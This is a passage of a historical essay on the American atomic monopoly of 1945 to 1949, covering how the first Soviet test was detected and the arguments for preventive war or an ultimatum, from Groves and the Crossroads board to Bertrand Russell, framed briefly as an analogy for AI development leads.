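# The American Nuclear Monopoly of 1945 to 1949, the Calls for Preventive Action, and Their Lessons for AI

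## The four years when only the United States had atomic bombs

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 16 July 1945, when its scientists exploded the first one in the New Mexico desert, to 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its own in Kazakhstan. During this monopoly of four years and about six weeks, the wartime alliance between the two countries broke up. Some officials, military officers and intellectuals argued that the United States should use its lead while it lasted, by going to war, threatening war or trading the lead for a binding agreement. Similar arguments have since appeared in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), where one developer could also reach a dangerous capability some time before anyone else.

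The main events were these:

- 16 July 1945: American scientists exploded a plutonium device in New Mexico, in the test they named Trinity.
- 6 August 1945: an American bomber dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima. Three days later another dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki, and on 14 August Japan accepted the Allied terms of surrender.
- 14 June 1946: the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, a scheme for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union did not accept.
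- February 1948: the Communist Party took full control of Czechoslovakia in a coup.
- 24 June 1948: Soviet forces closed the land and water routes into the western sectors of Berlin. The blockade lasted until 12 May 1949.
- 29 August 1949: the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Its makers called the device RDS-1, and the Americans called it Joe-1, after Stalin.
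- 3 September 1949: an American weather aircraft picked up debris from the explosion.
- 23 September 1949: President Harry Truman announced the Soviet test to the public.

The bomb was important in American planning partly because the country had lost so much of its other military strength. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1945-1947* (Schnabel, 1996), the official history of the senior American commanders, describes Western armies disbanding "in haste and disarray" while the Soviet Union kept nearly its wartime strength in Eastern Europe and the Far East. This was Washington's view, and the publishers did not revise the volume for later scholarship.

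### What a fission bomb needs

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus releases energy and one or more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If enough of the material is close enough together (a "critical mass"), the chain reaction sustains itself. For planning purposes, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, sets the minimum for a bomb at 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2001). That is enough for an explosion roughly the size of Nagasaki's.

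Nobody can mine either material in usable form. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction. Weapons-grade uranium is usually at least 90 percent uranium-235. Raising the share of uranium-235, called enrichment, is hard because the two isotopes are the same element and behave almost identically in chemical reactions. An enrichment plant has to separate them by repeatedly exploiting the very small difference in their weight.

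A bomb can use plutonium instead of enriched uranium, but making plutonium requires a nuclear reactor. Uranium-238 in the reactor's fuel absorbs neutrons, and some of it turns into plutonium. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium more easily than they can separate two isotopes, but the spent fuel is so radioactive that they must work by remote control behind heavy shielding. The National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium* gives a yield of one pound of plutonium from about 4,000 pounds of uranium, so a bomb containing 8 kilograms of plutonium would take about 32 tonnes of uranium. Ore that is 50 percent uranium would supply this from 64 tonnes. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that the Soviet Union often had to use ore containing only 1 or 2 percent uranium, in which case the same bomb would need between 1,600 and 3,200 tonnes of ore, not counting losses in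 processing.

In a gun-type bomb, such as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, an explosive charge drives two pieces of enriched uranium together. Plutonium would start to react too early in a gun, so the Trinity device and the Nagasaki bomb used implosion instead. Explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium squeezed it evenly from all sides.

*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the roughly $1.9 billion that the wartime American programme had spent by the end of 1945. About 80 percent paid for the plants that made the fissile material, chiefly the uranium works at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, whose design work popular histories dwell on, accounted for 4 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the total went to building facilities rather than operating them, as one would expect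 of a country preparing to produce bombs continuously rather than make only three.

The dates at Hanford also suggest that plutonium production held up the bomb. The Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* (2020) dates the start of construction on the first full-scale reactor, a 1,200-ton block of graphite with 2,004 tubes for fuel, to October 1943. The reactor started up on 26 September 1944, and the first plutonium left for Los Alamos in February 1945, five months before Trinity. Production was not the only source of delay, since the Los Alamos physicists were having serious trouble with implosion over the same period. Still, they could not have tested any design before there was plutonium to put in it, and the first shipment came 16 months after construction began, even though the programme had first call on the resources of the richest economy in the world.

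Physicists in many countries understood chain reactions and the general idea of enrichment before Hiroshima. In Wellerstein's account, they lacked the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering needed for the plants, and he thinks Germany's failure to reach the industrial stage matters far more than any mistakes in its physics. A rival starting in 1945 therefore had years of construction ahead of it, but nothing in the process was beyond a large state prepared to pay for it. The American, British and Canadian leaders said publicly in November 1945 that no single nation could have a monopoly of atomic weapons.

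### The lead window and the two kinds of first strike

A lead window is the time between when the leader first has a capability and when the first rival gets it. For the atomic bomb, this window was the four years of the American monopoly. People at the time knew when it had opened but could only guess when it would close. American intelligence estimated that the most probable date was mid-1953, which was almost four years too late.

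The United States kept its nuclear superiority for some years after its monopoly ended. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953, according to Burr (2009), who edits declassified nuclear documents at the National Security Archive in Washington.

A state that expects to lose its military lead has a reason to fight early if it thinks war is likely anyway, because the enemy is still weak. A war begun for this reason is called a preventive war, in which a state attacks to stop a rival from growing stronger, although the rival is not about to attack. In a pre-emptive war, a state attacks because it believes the enemy is about to.

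The usual example of pre-emption is the Six-Day War of 1967, in which Israel struck Egypt's air force while Arab armies were gathering on its borders. The political scientist Dan Reiter, cited by the Carnegie Council, counts only three pre-emptive wars in a century: the Six-Day War, the First World War and China's intervention in Korea. Even the 1967 case is open to dispute. *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, an article in the *Middle East Journal*, asks what criteria distinguish such a war from a preventive strike or a surprise attack.

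Israel's raid of 7 June 1981 on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor near Baghdad, is a clearer case of prevention, though it was a single air strike and not a war. Iraq had no atomic bombs to attack with, and Israel aimed to keep it from getting them. Noon Post's *Preemption and Prevention* describes the official justification as "preemptive", a common mistake. The foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray criticizes officials and analysts for confusing pre-emption with prevention, although only prevention is controversial.

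Before August 1949, the Soviet Union could not have been about to launch an atomic attack. Any American first strike during the monopoly would therefore have been preventive, whatever its advocates called it, unless a Soviet invasion of Western Europe was imminent.

### How the Americans learned of the Soviet test

In early 1947 nobody in the American government was watching for a foreign atomic test. Lewis Strauss, a former banker who had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, learned this in April. When he told James Forrestal, the Navy Secretary, Forrestal replied, "Hell! We must be doing it!", according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. In September General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, gave the air force the task of detecting foreign tests.

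Many experts thought long-range detection was hopeless. A panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, reported "grave doubts" in December 1947. Oppenheimer believed that an explosion high in the air would leave particles too few and too small to catch. American bomb tests at Eniwetok atoll in the Pacific the following spring proved him wrong. Filters trapped analysable debris thousands of miles away, while the seismic and acoustic instruments did poorly.

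By the spring of 1949 the air force was flying regular patrols with the WB-29, a weather version of the B-29 bomber. The crews did not know what they were looking for, only that every three hours they had to depressurise the aircraft and put a new sheet of filter paper in a holder, according to Northrup and Rock's account for the CIA's classified journal (Northrup had been technical director of the air force's detection office). On 3 September one of these aircraft flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson in Alaska. One sheet, after three hours at 18,000 feet, gave 85 radioactive counts a minute, above the alert threshold of 50. The threshold had been 100 until 1 August, so a few weeks earlier the technicians would have let this sheet pass. A second sheet from the same flight soon gave 153, which exceeded both thresholds.

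This was the 112th alert, and the previous 111 had all turned out to have natural causes, such as volcanoes and earthquakes. The air force responded with 92 special flights by 16 September, covering an area from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles, and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. The British flew their own sampling missions after Washington warned them.

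The radioactivity in the air could have come from a reactor accident rather than a bomb, so the samples went to Tracerlab, a private company with a laboratory in Berkeley, California. Chemists there worked out when the isotopes had formed, which they called their "radioactive birthdays". Fission creates many isotopes in known proportions, and each decays at its own rate. Barium-140 loses half its radioactivity in about 13 days and cerium-144 in about 285. If the ratio of barium to cerium was R₀ at the moment of fission and is R now, the time that has passed is ln(R₀/R) divided by the difference between their decay rates. A reactor makes these isotopes over weeks or months, while an explosion makes them all at once, and Tracerlab found that the isotopes in the samples had all formed at the same time. It estimated that time as midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, which was off by about an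 hour, although the air force's official report gave only a range of days.

The debris also showed what kind of bomb it was. Burr writes that the detection office concluded it was a plutonium bomb with a uranium tamper, the heavy shell around the core that holds it together for an instant longer while it reacts. This was the Nagasaki design. Navy scientists had independent evidence from rainwater collected from aluminium roofs in Washington and on Kodiak Island in Alaska. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford recall in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* that their laboratory separated a trace of plutonium from the Kodiak samples and confirmed its identity from the tracks its particles left in photographic emulsion.

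In mid-September, a Defense Department research board that had long thought long-range detection too expensive ordered a freeze on further spending on it. The detection office persuaded the chairman to reverse the order. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, then led a panel that reviewed the evidence and agreed that it was consistent with an atomic bomb.

Truman received a first, cautious report of abnormal radioactivity on 9 September, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. On 23 September he told the public that "within recent weeks an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R.", in a statement reproduced by the Truman Library (1949). History News Network says the announcement was meant to pre-empt Soviet boasting. Northrup and Rock add that officials were still discussing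 its text and timing when a caller warned them that a rumour of the test would be on the streets within the hour. The two accounts are compatible, since the rumour could have determined when the announcement was made without being the reason for it.

Burr writes that Soviet leaders wanted to keep the test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work, and that they did not know the Americans could detect it. Without the patrols, the American government might have gone on planning for months as though it still had a monopoly.

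### Four positions on what to do with the lead

While the American lead lasted, people took four main positions on what to do about it. Some wanted a preventive war before the Soviet Union had bombs of its own. Others preferred an ultimatum, a demand backed by a stated threat of war if Moscow refused. A third group hoped for an agreement to place dangerous atomic work in every country, including the United States, under international control. The fourth position, which American policy eventually settled on, was to keep the lead for as long as possible and resist Soviet expansion without starting a war to undo Soviet power, a policy known as containment. The disagreement was partly moral, but much of it was about three questions of fact: how long the lead would last, what the bombs could do to a country as large as the Soviet Union, and whether a later war with atomic bombs on both sides was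 coming. Someone who expected a short lead and a certain war had a reason to act quickly, provided that the bombs could win. If they could not, an ultimatum was as doubtful as a strike, because it relied on the same threat. If no great war was coming, there was much less to gain from starting one.

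## The case for striking first

The argument for a preventive war against the Soviet Union had four premises:

- The American monopoly will end.
- A later war is likely, and it will be far worse than a war now, because both sides will have atomic bombs.
- The United States can win a war now.
- Winning it will keep the Soviet Union from getting atomic bombs afterwards.

Almost everybody accepted that the monopoly would end, and they disagreed only about when. The idea that a later war would be worse also had official support. In a 1946 paper, later published by the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that an atomic arms race was certain if international control failed. They added that atomic weapons work best against highly developed countries with centralized industries, such as the United States. An exchange of bombs might therefore hurt the Americans more than the Russians.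 People disagreed much more about whether a later war was likely, whether the United States could win a war now, and what would happen after a victory.

### Groves and the Crossroads board

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who had directed the wartime bomb programme, gave an early version of the argument in a January 1946 memorandum, which appears in the State Department's collection of documents from that year, *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*. Groves wrote that if Americans were truly realistic, they would not let any foreign power make or possess atomic weapons unless it was a firm ally that they trusted completely. If another country began to make them, a realistic United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat.

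Groves was describing what a realistic country would do, and he thought the United States was too idealistic to do it. He gave no date or plan for an attack. The Soviet programme was already under way when he wrote, so by his test the time to act had come, if the United States could find the plants.

A more detailed proposal came from a board of advisers to the Joint Chiefs. In July 1946, in Operation Crossroads, the army and navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effects on warships. The board that evaluated the tests had three civilians and four generals and admirals, and its chairman was Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its instructions were to comment on strategy as well as on damage to ships.

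The board's text in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Proposed Release of an Extracted Version of the Final Report* (1947) starts from the value of surprise. An aggressor who struck suddenly with a number of atomic bombs might ensure the defeat of an initially stronger country. Fighters, radar and shelters could protect a few important sites but not cities, so "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense". The United States had traditionally waited for an enemy to attack, and the board thought that continuing to do so would invite catastrophe.

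It therefore wanted Congress to redefine aggression to include an "incipient attack", such as the readying of atomic weapons. Congress would turn the definition into standing orders requiring the President, after consulting the Cabinet, to use atomic bombs when the conditions were met. Congress would revise the definition from time to time and decide whether to publish it. Keeping it secret would have had a drawback, because a rival would not have known which actions to avoid.

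Most of this describes pre-emption, because the President would be striking a country that was preparing to attack. In one passage the board went further, writing that stockpiling fissile material might be harmless when one country did it but might call for swift action, as soon as the United States discovered it, when another did. A country that is making plutonium can be years from attacking anyone, so bombing it for that reason would be preventive war. The National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016) describes the whole proposal as giving presidents licence to wage preventive war, which fits this passage better than the rest. Yet the board's first recommendation was that the Joint Chiefs support plans for a guaranteed peace, because it believed that only the abolition of war would fully protect civilization.

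The proposal depended on intelligence that the United States did not have. The board acknowledged this and asked for a far more effective intelligence service than the country had ever had. The Soviet test took Washington by surprise two years later, so a President with the board's standing orders would have had no warning to act on.

### What the Joint Chiefs and Forrestal did with the report

The board held its last meeting on 24 June 1947. By 30 July James Forrestal, then still Navy Secretary, had arranged for President Truman's naval aide to receive a copy, according to a memorandum by Rear Admiral Parsons (1947), in *Final Report of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Evaluation Board*. In December the Joint Chiefs separately considered whether to publish a censored version. They bracketed the passages on redefining aggression and wrote that these were basically political and therefore beyond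 their purview, and that Truman should look at them before deciding on any release.

Compton accepted this arrangement on the board's behalf, but he pointed out that if Truman removed the bracketed passages on incipient attack, one sentence would need changing. The board had written that the United States must be able to overwhelm an enemy who "prepares an attack", and this would have to become an enemy who "attacks". The Joint Chiefs agreed to the change, which would have made the board's recommendation one of retaliation instead of a first strike.

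In their paper, the Joint Chiefs asked the President to decide whether the public should read the passages, and they neither endorsed nor opposed the policy. Historians have read more into the paper than that. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, writes that the Chiefs agreed the President should consider reorienting strategy to allow an offensive strike. Forrestal, who had become Secretary of Defense in September, attached a covering letter that drew attention to the same passages and wrote of atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack. Gentile thinks he was hedging, but the board had already used the word in this odd sense, so Forrestal may have been copying it.

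Some board members wanted the public to know, and Bradley Dewey, a chemical manufacturer, felt strongly enough to plan his own statement. As late as January 1949, an official of the Research and Development Board (1949), the Defense Department's committee on military science, suggested that a small high-level group prepare a restatement instead of releasing the report under pressure. He wanted to keep the group's appointment quiet in case its advice was vetoed too, which would cause "a second embarrassing episode". State and Defense Department officials objected to publication, and the report remained secret until 1975.

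### Officers, a mathematician and a Navy Secretary

Several officers held similar views in private or in professional journals. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a member of the Crossroads board, advocated a preventive war with atomic weapons in a classified memorandum in April 1948, according to Gentile. A 1947 article in the air force's professional journal changed the old saying about offence and defence to "the best defense is the first offense in force". A year later, a colonel wrote in the same journal that if the public understood the dangers of the atomic age, it would give the government the power to act against an enemy preparing to attack.

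The officers who called for preventive war were distinct from the war planners, though the two groups were often colleagues. The Joint Chiefs' staffs wrote several plans for an atomic air offensive against the Soviet Union, but the studies behind them assumed that any war would start because Moscow had misjudged the risks. Such plans set out how to fight a war without settling who should start it. Gentile is right that the planners and the advocates shared a theory of air power, in which bombers win by destroying the enemy's industry and do better if they strike first. That theory made preventive war thinkable, but an officer could accept it without wanting to start a war.

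One document comes close to calling for preventive war. In February 1947 the Joint Chiefs advised those planning industrial mobilization that the United States might have to recognize early that war was "practically at hand", because entering it early would bring important military advantages. But they were discussing a war that was already coming. Bernard Brodie, a leading strategist of the period, later wrote that preventive war had been a live issue before 1950 among "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans. That seems to describe its open supporters better than Gentile's "widespread", although Gentile also counts people who accepted the logic without asking for a war.

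The most famous remark in favour of preventive war is second-hand. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who had worked on the implosion bomb, supposedly answered people who proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow by asking why not today, and if today at five o'clock, why not at one. Writers who quote these words are relying on the journalist Clay Blair, who attributed them to von Neumann in *Life* magazine in February 1957, shortly after von Neumann's death. Von Neumann did tell a Senate committee that he was violently anti-communist and more militaristic than the norm, which makes the remark plausible, but someone could hold both attitudes without supporting preventive war.

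The two best-known public statements came in the summer of 1950, after the monopoly had ended and the Korean War had begun. On 25 August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews spoke at the Boston naval shipyard. *What Are We Waiting For*, an essay on the controversy, recounts how he described the American revolutionaries as "aggressors for freedom" for starting a war with Britain, and called on the country to become "aggressors for peace". He said the United States should be ready to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation".

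Major General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, was more specific. "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week," he said, if someone gave him the order. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) took "nests" to mean bomb factories. Anderson had lectured officers along these lines for years and kept his job, but after he said it in a newspaper interview, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force Chief of Staff, removed him as commandant within about a week of Matthews's speech. The administration disowned Matthews's remarks, but he remained Navy Secretary until the following summer, when Truman made him ambassador to Ireland.

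By then it was harder to argue that the United States could win quickly. TIME conceded that American superiority would never be greater, which was the main argument for acting. But it guessed that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 60 bombs, and bombing the factories would not destroy bombs already hidden elsewhere. Meanwhile the Red Army would overrun Western Europe, which TIME thought would be worth more to the Soviet Union than everything American atomic bombs could destroy. The guess was probably too high, given how slowly Soviet production began, but the danger to Western Europe did not depend on Soviet bombs and had existed throughout the monopoly.

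Many members of the public thought victory would be easy. According to *What Are We Waiting For*, supporters who wrote to Matthews often had no idea how many bombs the country had or how hard it would be to deliver them. One supporter, Edwin Hopkins of New York, sent him the words of a marching song.

### How likely does the later war have to be?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the case depends on each premise. Suppose a war now would do 10 units of harm and a later war would do 100. If p is the chance of the later war if the United States waits, the expected harm of waiting is 100p. On these terms, a strike makes sense if its own expected harm, including harm from any later war that happens anyway, is lower.

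If a strike is certain to end the danger, the loss from striking is 10. The expected loss from waiting is 100p, where p is the probability of a later war, so striking is better when p exceeds 0.10. Someone who accepts the other premises would therefore favor a strike even if they thought the chance of a later war was only slightly above one in ten.

Suppose the strike succeeds only half the time, and that failure leaves the chance of a later war at p. The expected loss from striking is 10 plus half of 100p, or 10 + 50p. This is less than 100p when p exceeds 0.20. The threshold has doubled because the United States fights a war now in every case but removes the risk of a later one in only half of them.

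Finally, suppose that a failed strike also doubles the chance of a later war, up to certainty. When p is 0.5 or less, the expected loss from striking is 10 plus half of 200p, or 10 + 100p. This is always 10 more than the expected loss from waiting, because the one-in-two chance of failure offsets the doubled chance of war. When p is above 0.5, failure makes the later war certain, and the expected loss from striking is 10 + 50 = 60. Striking is then better than waiting only if p exceeds 0.60.

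| Assumption about the strike | Expected cost of striking | It pays when | Premise it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| It surely ends the danger | 10 | p > 0.10 | A later war is likely |
| It succeeds half the time, and failure leaves p unchanged | 10 + 50p | p > 0.20 | The United States can win now |
| It succeeds half the time, and failure doubles p, up to certainty | 10 + 100p if p is at most 0.5, otherwise 60 | p > 0.60 | The rival will stay disarmed, rather than recover and seek revenge |

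The thresholds also depend on how much harm the first war does. If losing Western Europe raises that harm from 10 to 40, the three thresholds become 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90. The same calculation explains why von Neumann's reported remark sounds reasonable to someone who is certain that war is coming. When p is 1, striking first is the better choice in all three of the original cases, and the enemy grows stronger with every month of delay. Most of the argument depends on that certainty, which the calculation assumes.

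Some historical evidence supports the pessimistic assumption that a strike can increase the danger. In the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), Silverstone, who teaches international relations at West Point, describes what he calls the preventive war paradox: an attacker can hit every target or win every battle and still create the greater danger it feared, because the attack deepens the rivalry and gives the other side a reason for revenge. In 2,500 years of history, he found only two attackers that escaped this. Rome destroyed Carthage, and Israel bombed a Syrian nuclear site in 2007 and then quietly offered to say nothing about it if Syria did the same.

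His count depends on what he includes. *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (Gray, 2007) finds that prevention has been among the motives for most wars, and a list that broad might contain more successes. No one can observe what would have happened if the attackers had waited, either. Carthage still matters for the American case because Rome removed the threat by destroying an entire society. The United States of 1946 had disbanded most of its army and could not have occupied the Soviet Union. Without an occupation, it would have had to find and bomb any new plants for as long as Soviet leaders kept trying to build them.

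Advocates of striking first argued that Britain and France could have prevented the Second World War by attacking Hitler early, and that Stalin was now in Hitler's place. Silverstone's research on the crisis of March 1936 makes this argument less convincing. When German troops entered the Rhineland, which the Versailles Treaty had demilitarized, the French government was willing to push them out if Britain gave political support. British leaders refused because they thought using force would guarantee another great war, and they had no clear idea of what Hitler would do later. Ten years later, American officials were equally uncertain about Stalin.

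### Why a Soviet promise would not have been enough

Two sides that both foresee a ruinous war can still fail to make a deal, even when neither is irrational or misinformed. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). A rising state can promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is strong. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and treats preventive war as one of its results.

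Another invented example illustrates the difficulty. Two states are disputing something worth 100. The leading state has a 90 percent chance of winning a war today but only a 50 percent chance in five years. Each side would lose 10 by fighting at either date. Fighting today is therefore worth 80 to the leader (90 − 10) and nothing to the rising state (10 − 10). Both would do better if the rising state promised to leave the leader 85 for good and kept 15.

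In five years, however, a war would be worth 40 to each of them. The rising state would then have no reason to accept less than 40, so the leader could expect 60 at most. The leader can foresee this, and because it could get 80 by fighting now, it attacks even if the rising state's promise is sincere. To prevent the war, the rising state would have to hand over enough in advance or give up whatever will make it stronger, which for the Soviet Union was its atomic programme. This is why international control seemed to offer a way to avoid war.

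Under this theory, the advocates did not need to show that Stalin was planning a war, because the change in power was enough to make his assurances unreliable. But the theory does not show that a later war was likely. In the example there is no later war, since both states would prefer a bargain that gives the leader somewhere between 40 and 60. As Fearon emphasizes, a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Anderson and the Crossroads board instead feared an atomic attack on American cities. To argue that such an attack was likely, they also had to assume that Soviet leaders would attack despite the damage American bombs would do to their own country.

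### The moral objection and the reply

A preventive war would have killed many people to avert an attack that might never have come. Gray, who thinks such wars are occasionally justified, calls them "shooting on suspicion". Many Americans also believed that their country did not start wars, and they remembered Pearl Harbor as a crime. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, names this aversion as probably the main reason the United States did not exploit its monopoly. According to the study, people condemn preventive war more than pre-emption because peace was still possible when the attacker chose to fight. This objection is much weaker for anyone who believes war was coming anyway, so the moral dispute depended in part on the same estimate of p.

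The advocates replied that striking first could be self-defence. Anderson had already made this argument in an official 1947 report on the air war against Japan. He argued that an enemy commits an overt act of war when it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction, and that destroying that force before the enemy can use it is "defensive action and not aggression".

The reply has some legal tradition behind it. Gray contrasts two American statesmen. In 1842 Daniel Webster would allow a first strike only when the threat was so close that there was no time for anything else, while in 1914 Elihu Root would let a state act early enough to protect itself. Gray prefers Root's looser rule, but would permit a strike only if other means are expected to fail, the danger is intolerable, the benefits far outweigh the harm, and military success is highly probable.

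Anderson's version had no such conditions, and it depended heavily on the word "intended". American officials could count Soviet factories and aircraft more easily than they could discover what Soviet leaders meant to do with them. Soviet leaders could also have used his definition to call American preparations an overt act of war and claim the right to strike. By 1947 the United States was building an atomic force for use against the Soviet Union, and the head of its Air War College was teaching officers the advantages of attacking first.

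Anderson was defending an attack on a military force, but the bomb was best suited to destroying cities. The Crossroads board had concluded from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Bikini that it was "pre-eminently a weapon for use against human life and activities" in large urban and industrial areas. Even if self-defence justified destroying Soviet bombers and bomb factories, it would not obviously have justified killing the people who lived around them.

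## The case for an ultimatum

An ultimatum seemed to offer the gains of a preventive war without the killing. The United States and its allies would demand that the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy or, in bolder versions, join a world government. If Stalin gave way, the atomic arms race would never start.

The best-known supporter of this idea was Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, who had gone to prison for campaigning against the First World War and later led protests against nuclear weapons. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, calls him a "non-absolute pacifist", someone who thinks war is evil but accepts a few wars as necessary. Russell had supported the war against Hitler, and in October 1945 he allowed that nations setting up a military government for the world might also have to fight a country that resisted, provided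 they could win without exhausting themselves.

### What Russell proposed, and when

Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, separates three policies that people have attributed to Russell:

- War outright: the West should attack the Soviet Union now or soon.
- An ultimatum expected to succeed: the West should go to war unless Soviet leaders agree to international controls, and they probably will agree.
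- An ultimatum expected to fail: the West should go to war unless they agree, and they probably will not.

Perkins concludes that Russell never advocated war outright. From 1945 to 1947, Russell publicly advocated an ultimatum that he expected to succeed. The only time he advocated one that he expected to fail was in a private letter to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in California.

| Date | Occasion | What Russell wrote or said | Closest formula |
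|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1945 | Letter to his friend Gamel Brenan | Only an American war on Russia within two years, followed by a world empire, could save the world, but he "should not dream of advocating" it | War outright, which he declines to advocate |
| 20 October 1945 | Article in *Cavalcade* | Russia should join a world confederation. If it still refused after time to think, war would be justified | An ultimatum, with no clear forecast |
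| 3 December 1947 | Speech to the Royal Empire Society | An alliance should tell Russia to join or face war, and he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce" | An ultimatum expected to succeed |
| 6 March 1948 | Article in *The New Leader* | The West should make the threat, but he had "no opinion" on whether Moscow would yield | An ultimatum, with no forecast |
| 5 May 1948 | Letter to Marseille | War would be worth its terrible price, and the Russians would not yield without it | An ultimatum expected to fail |
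| 20 November 1948 | Answer to a question at Westminster School | War before Russia had the bomb would be better than war afterwards | Disputed |
| 3 September 1949 | Article in *The New Leader* | The West should insist on international control, "even to the point of war, if necessary" | An ultimatum, with some hope of success |

Russell's *Cavalcade* article was more aggressive than a summary suggests. He added that a *casus belli*, a ground for war, "would not be difficult to find", which suggests he thought war would need a reason beyond Soviet refusal. But in the same article he admitted that his plan was utopian and offered a milder one, in which the United States could keep its bombs and protect any country that allied with it and agreed not to make its own.

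Russell's public statements were most optimistic in 1947. In one speech he called it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way, and said that if it did not, a war in the next year or two might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin". But on 24 November, nine days before he spoke to the Royal Empire Society, he wrote to Albert Einstein that the only hope of peace, "and that a slender one", lay in frightening Russia. The letter, which Perkins mentions in a footnote, weakens his claim that Russell advocated the threat only as long as he thought it would work.

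Marseille had suggested forcing inspectors on the Soviet Union. Russell's reply, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948* (Russell, 1948), points out that compulsory inspection would legally be an act of war, so the suggestion amounted to Russell's own proposal. He was franker about the consequences of war than he had been in his speeches. Military strategists had told him that neither air power nor atomic bombs could keep the Russians from reaching the Straits of Dover. The first atomic bombs would have to fall on Western Europe, because Russia would be out of reach, and the region would be "lost to civilization for centuries". Russell still thought war would be worth while.

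Perkins treats this letter as an unequivocal case of an ultimatum expected to fail. Russell did expect Moscow to refuse, but the letter also contains an argument for delay. The strategists believed that in a few years the West would be stronger and Russia would still have no atomic bombs. Russell wrote that waiting would be "an immeasurable boon" if it let the West hold its lines in Germany and Italy. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb less than 16 months later. Blitz attributes the letter's violent tone partly to the Berlin blockade, but the full blockade did not begin until seven weeks after Russell wrote the letter.

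Russell spoke at Westminster School in London in the fifth month of the Berlin blockade. An audience member asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war. Russell replied that there were three alternatives "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in". The West could fight before Russia had atomic bombs and win fairly quickly, fight afterwards and win amid frightful carnage, or submit. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and said the choice between the other two was clear. The next day's *Observer* carried the headline "Fight Before Russia Finds Atom Bomb".

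Nigel Lawson, who heard the talk as a pupil and went on to become Britain's finance minister, recalled decades later that Russell had advocated a nuclear attack. Nicholas Griffin, the editor of Russell's letters, objected that Lawson had left out the "if". Lawson replied that Russell expected the condition to hold. This was a fair point, since anyone who accepts a conditional and believes its first half must also accept the second, and Russell had written in April that he expected a war. But he was ranking possible wars in answer to a question about survival. In the talk itself he had recommended strengthening the Western alliance, in the hope that the Russians would see they could not win. He had not proposed that the West start a war, though some listeners understandably thought he had.

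In his last statement in the table, Russell urged the West to use its atomic advantage. It appeared five days after the Soviet test ended the monopoly, on the day an American aircraft collected the first debris from that test.

### Denials and an admission

A week after the Westminster School talk, Russell wrote to *The Observer* that he had urged only a readiness to use force, not immediate war. In November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club still voted by 28 to 8 to condemn his statements on "the desirability of a preventive war", according to Bone. The next month, in his Nobel lecture, Russell suggested that cities provide pools of mechanical sharks for people who craved excitement, and that anyone advocating preventive war spend two hours a day with the sharks.

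In 1951 Russell acknowledged in the *New Statesman* that he had once hoped threats might induce the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan. Two years later he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the 1948 letter in 1954. When the BBC's John Freeman asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, Russell replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He explained that he had wanted to put great pressure on Russia, with war as a possible last step, and had thought Russia would probably give way.

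Most of these statements are consistent if Russell meant only outright war when he denied supporting "preventive war", but included an ultimatum when he admitted supporting it. His later claim that he had completely forgotten ever favouring threats is much harder to accept, because he had described them in print in 1951. Perkins and Blitz each offer an explanation, though neither can show what Russell was thinking. Perkins suspects that he wanted to draw attention away from the Marseille letter, which could have damaged him as a leader of the peace movement. Blitz thinks that years of hostile questions wore him down until he confused his own positions.

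### Churchill and Burnham

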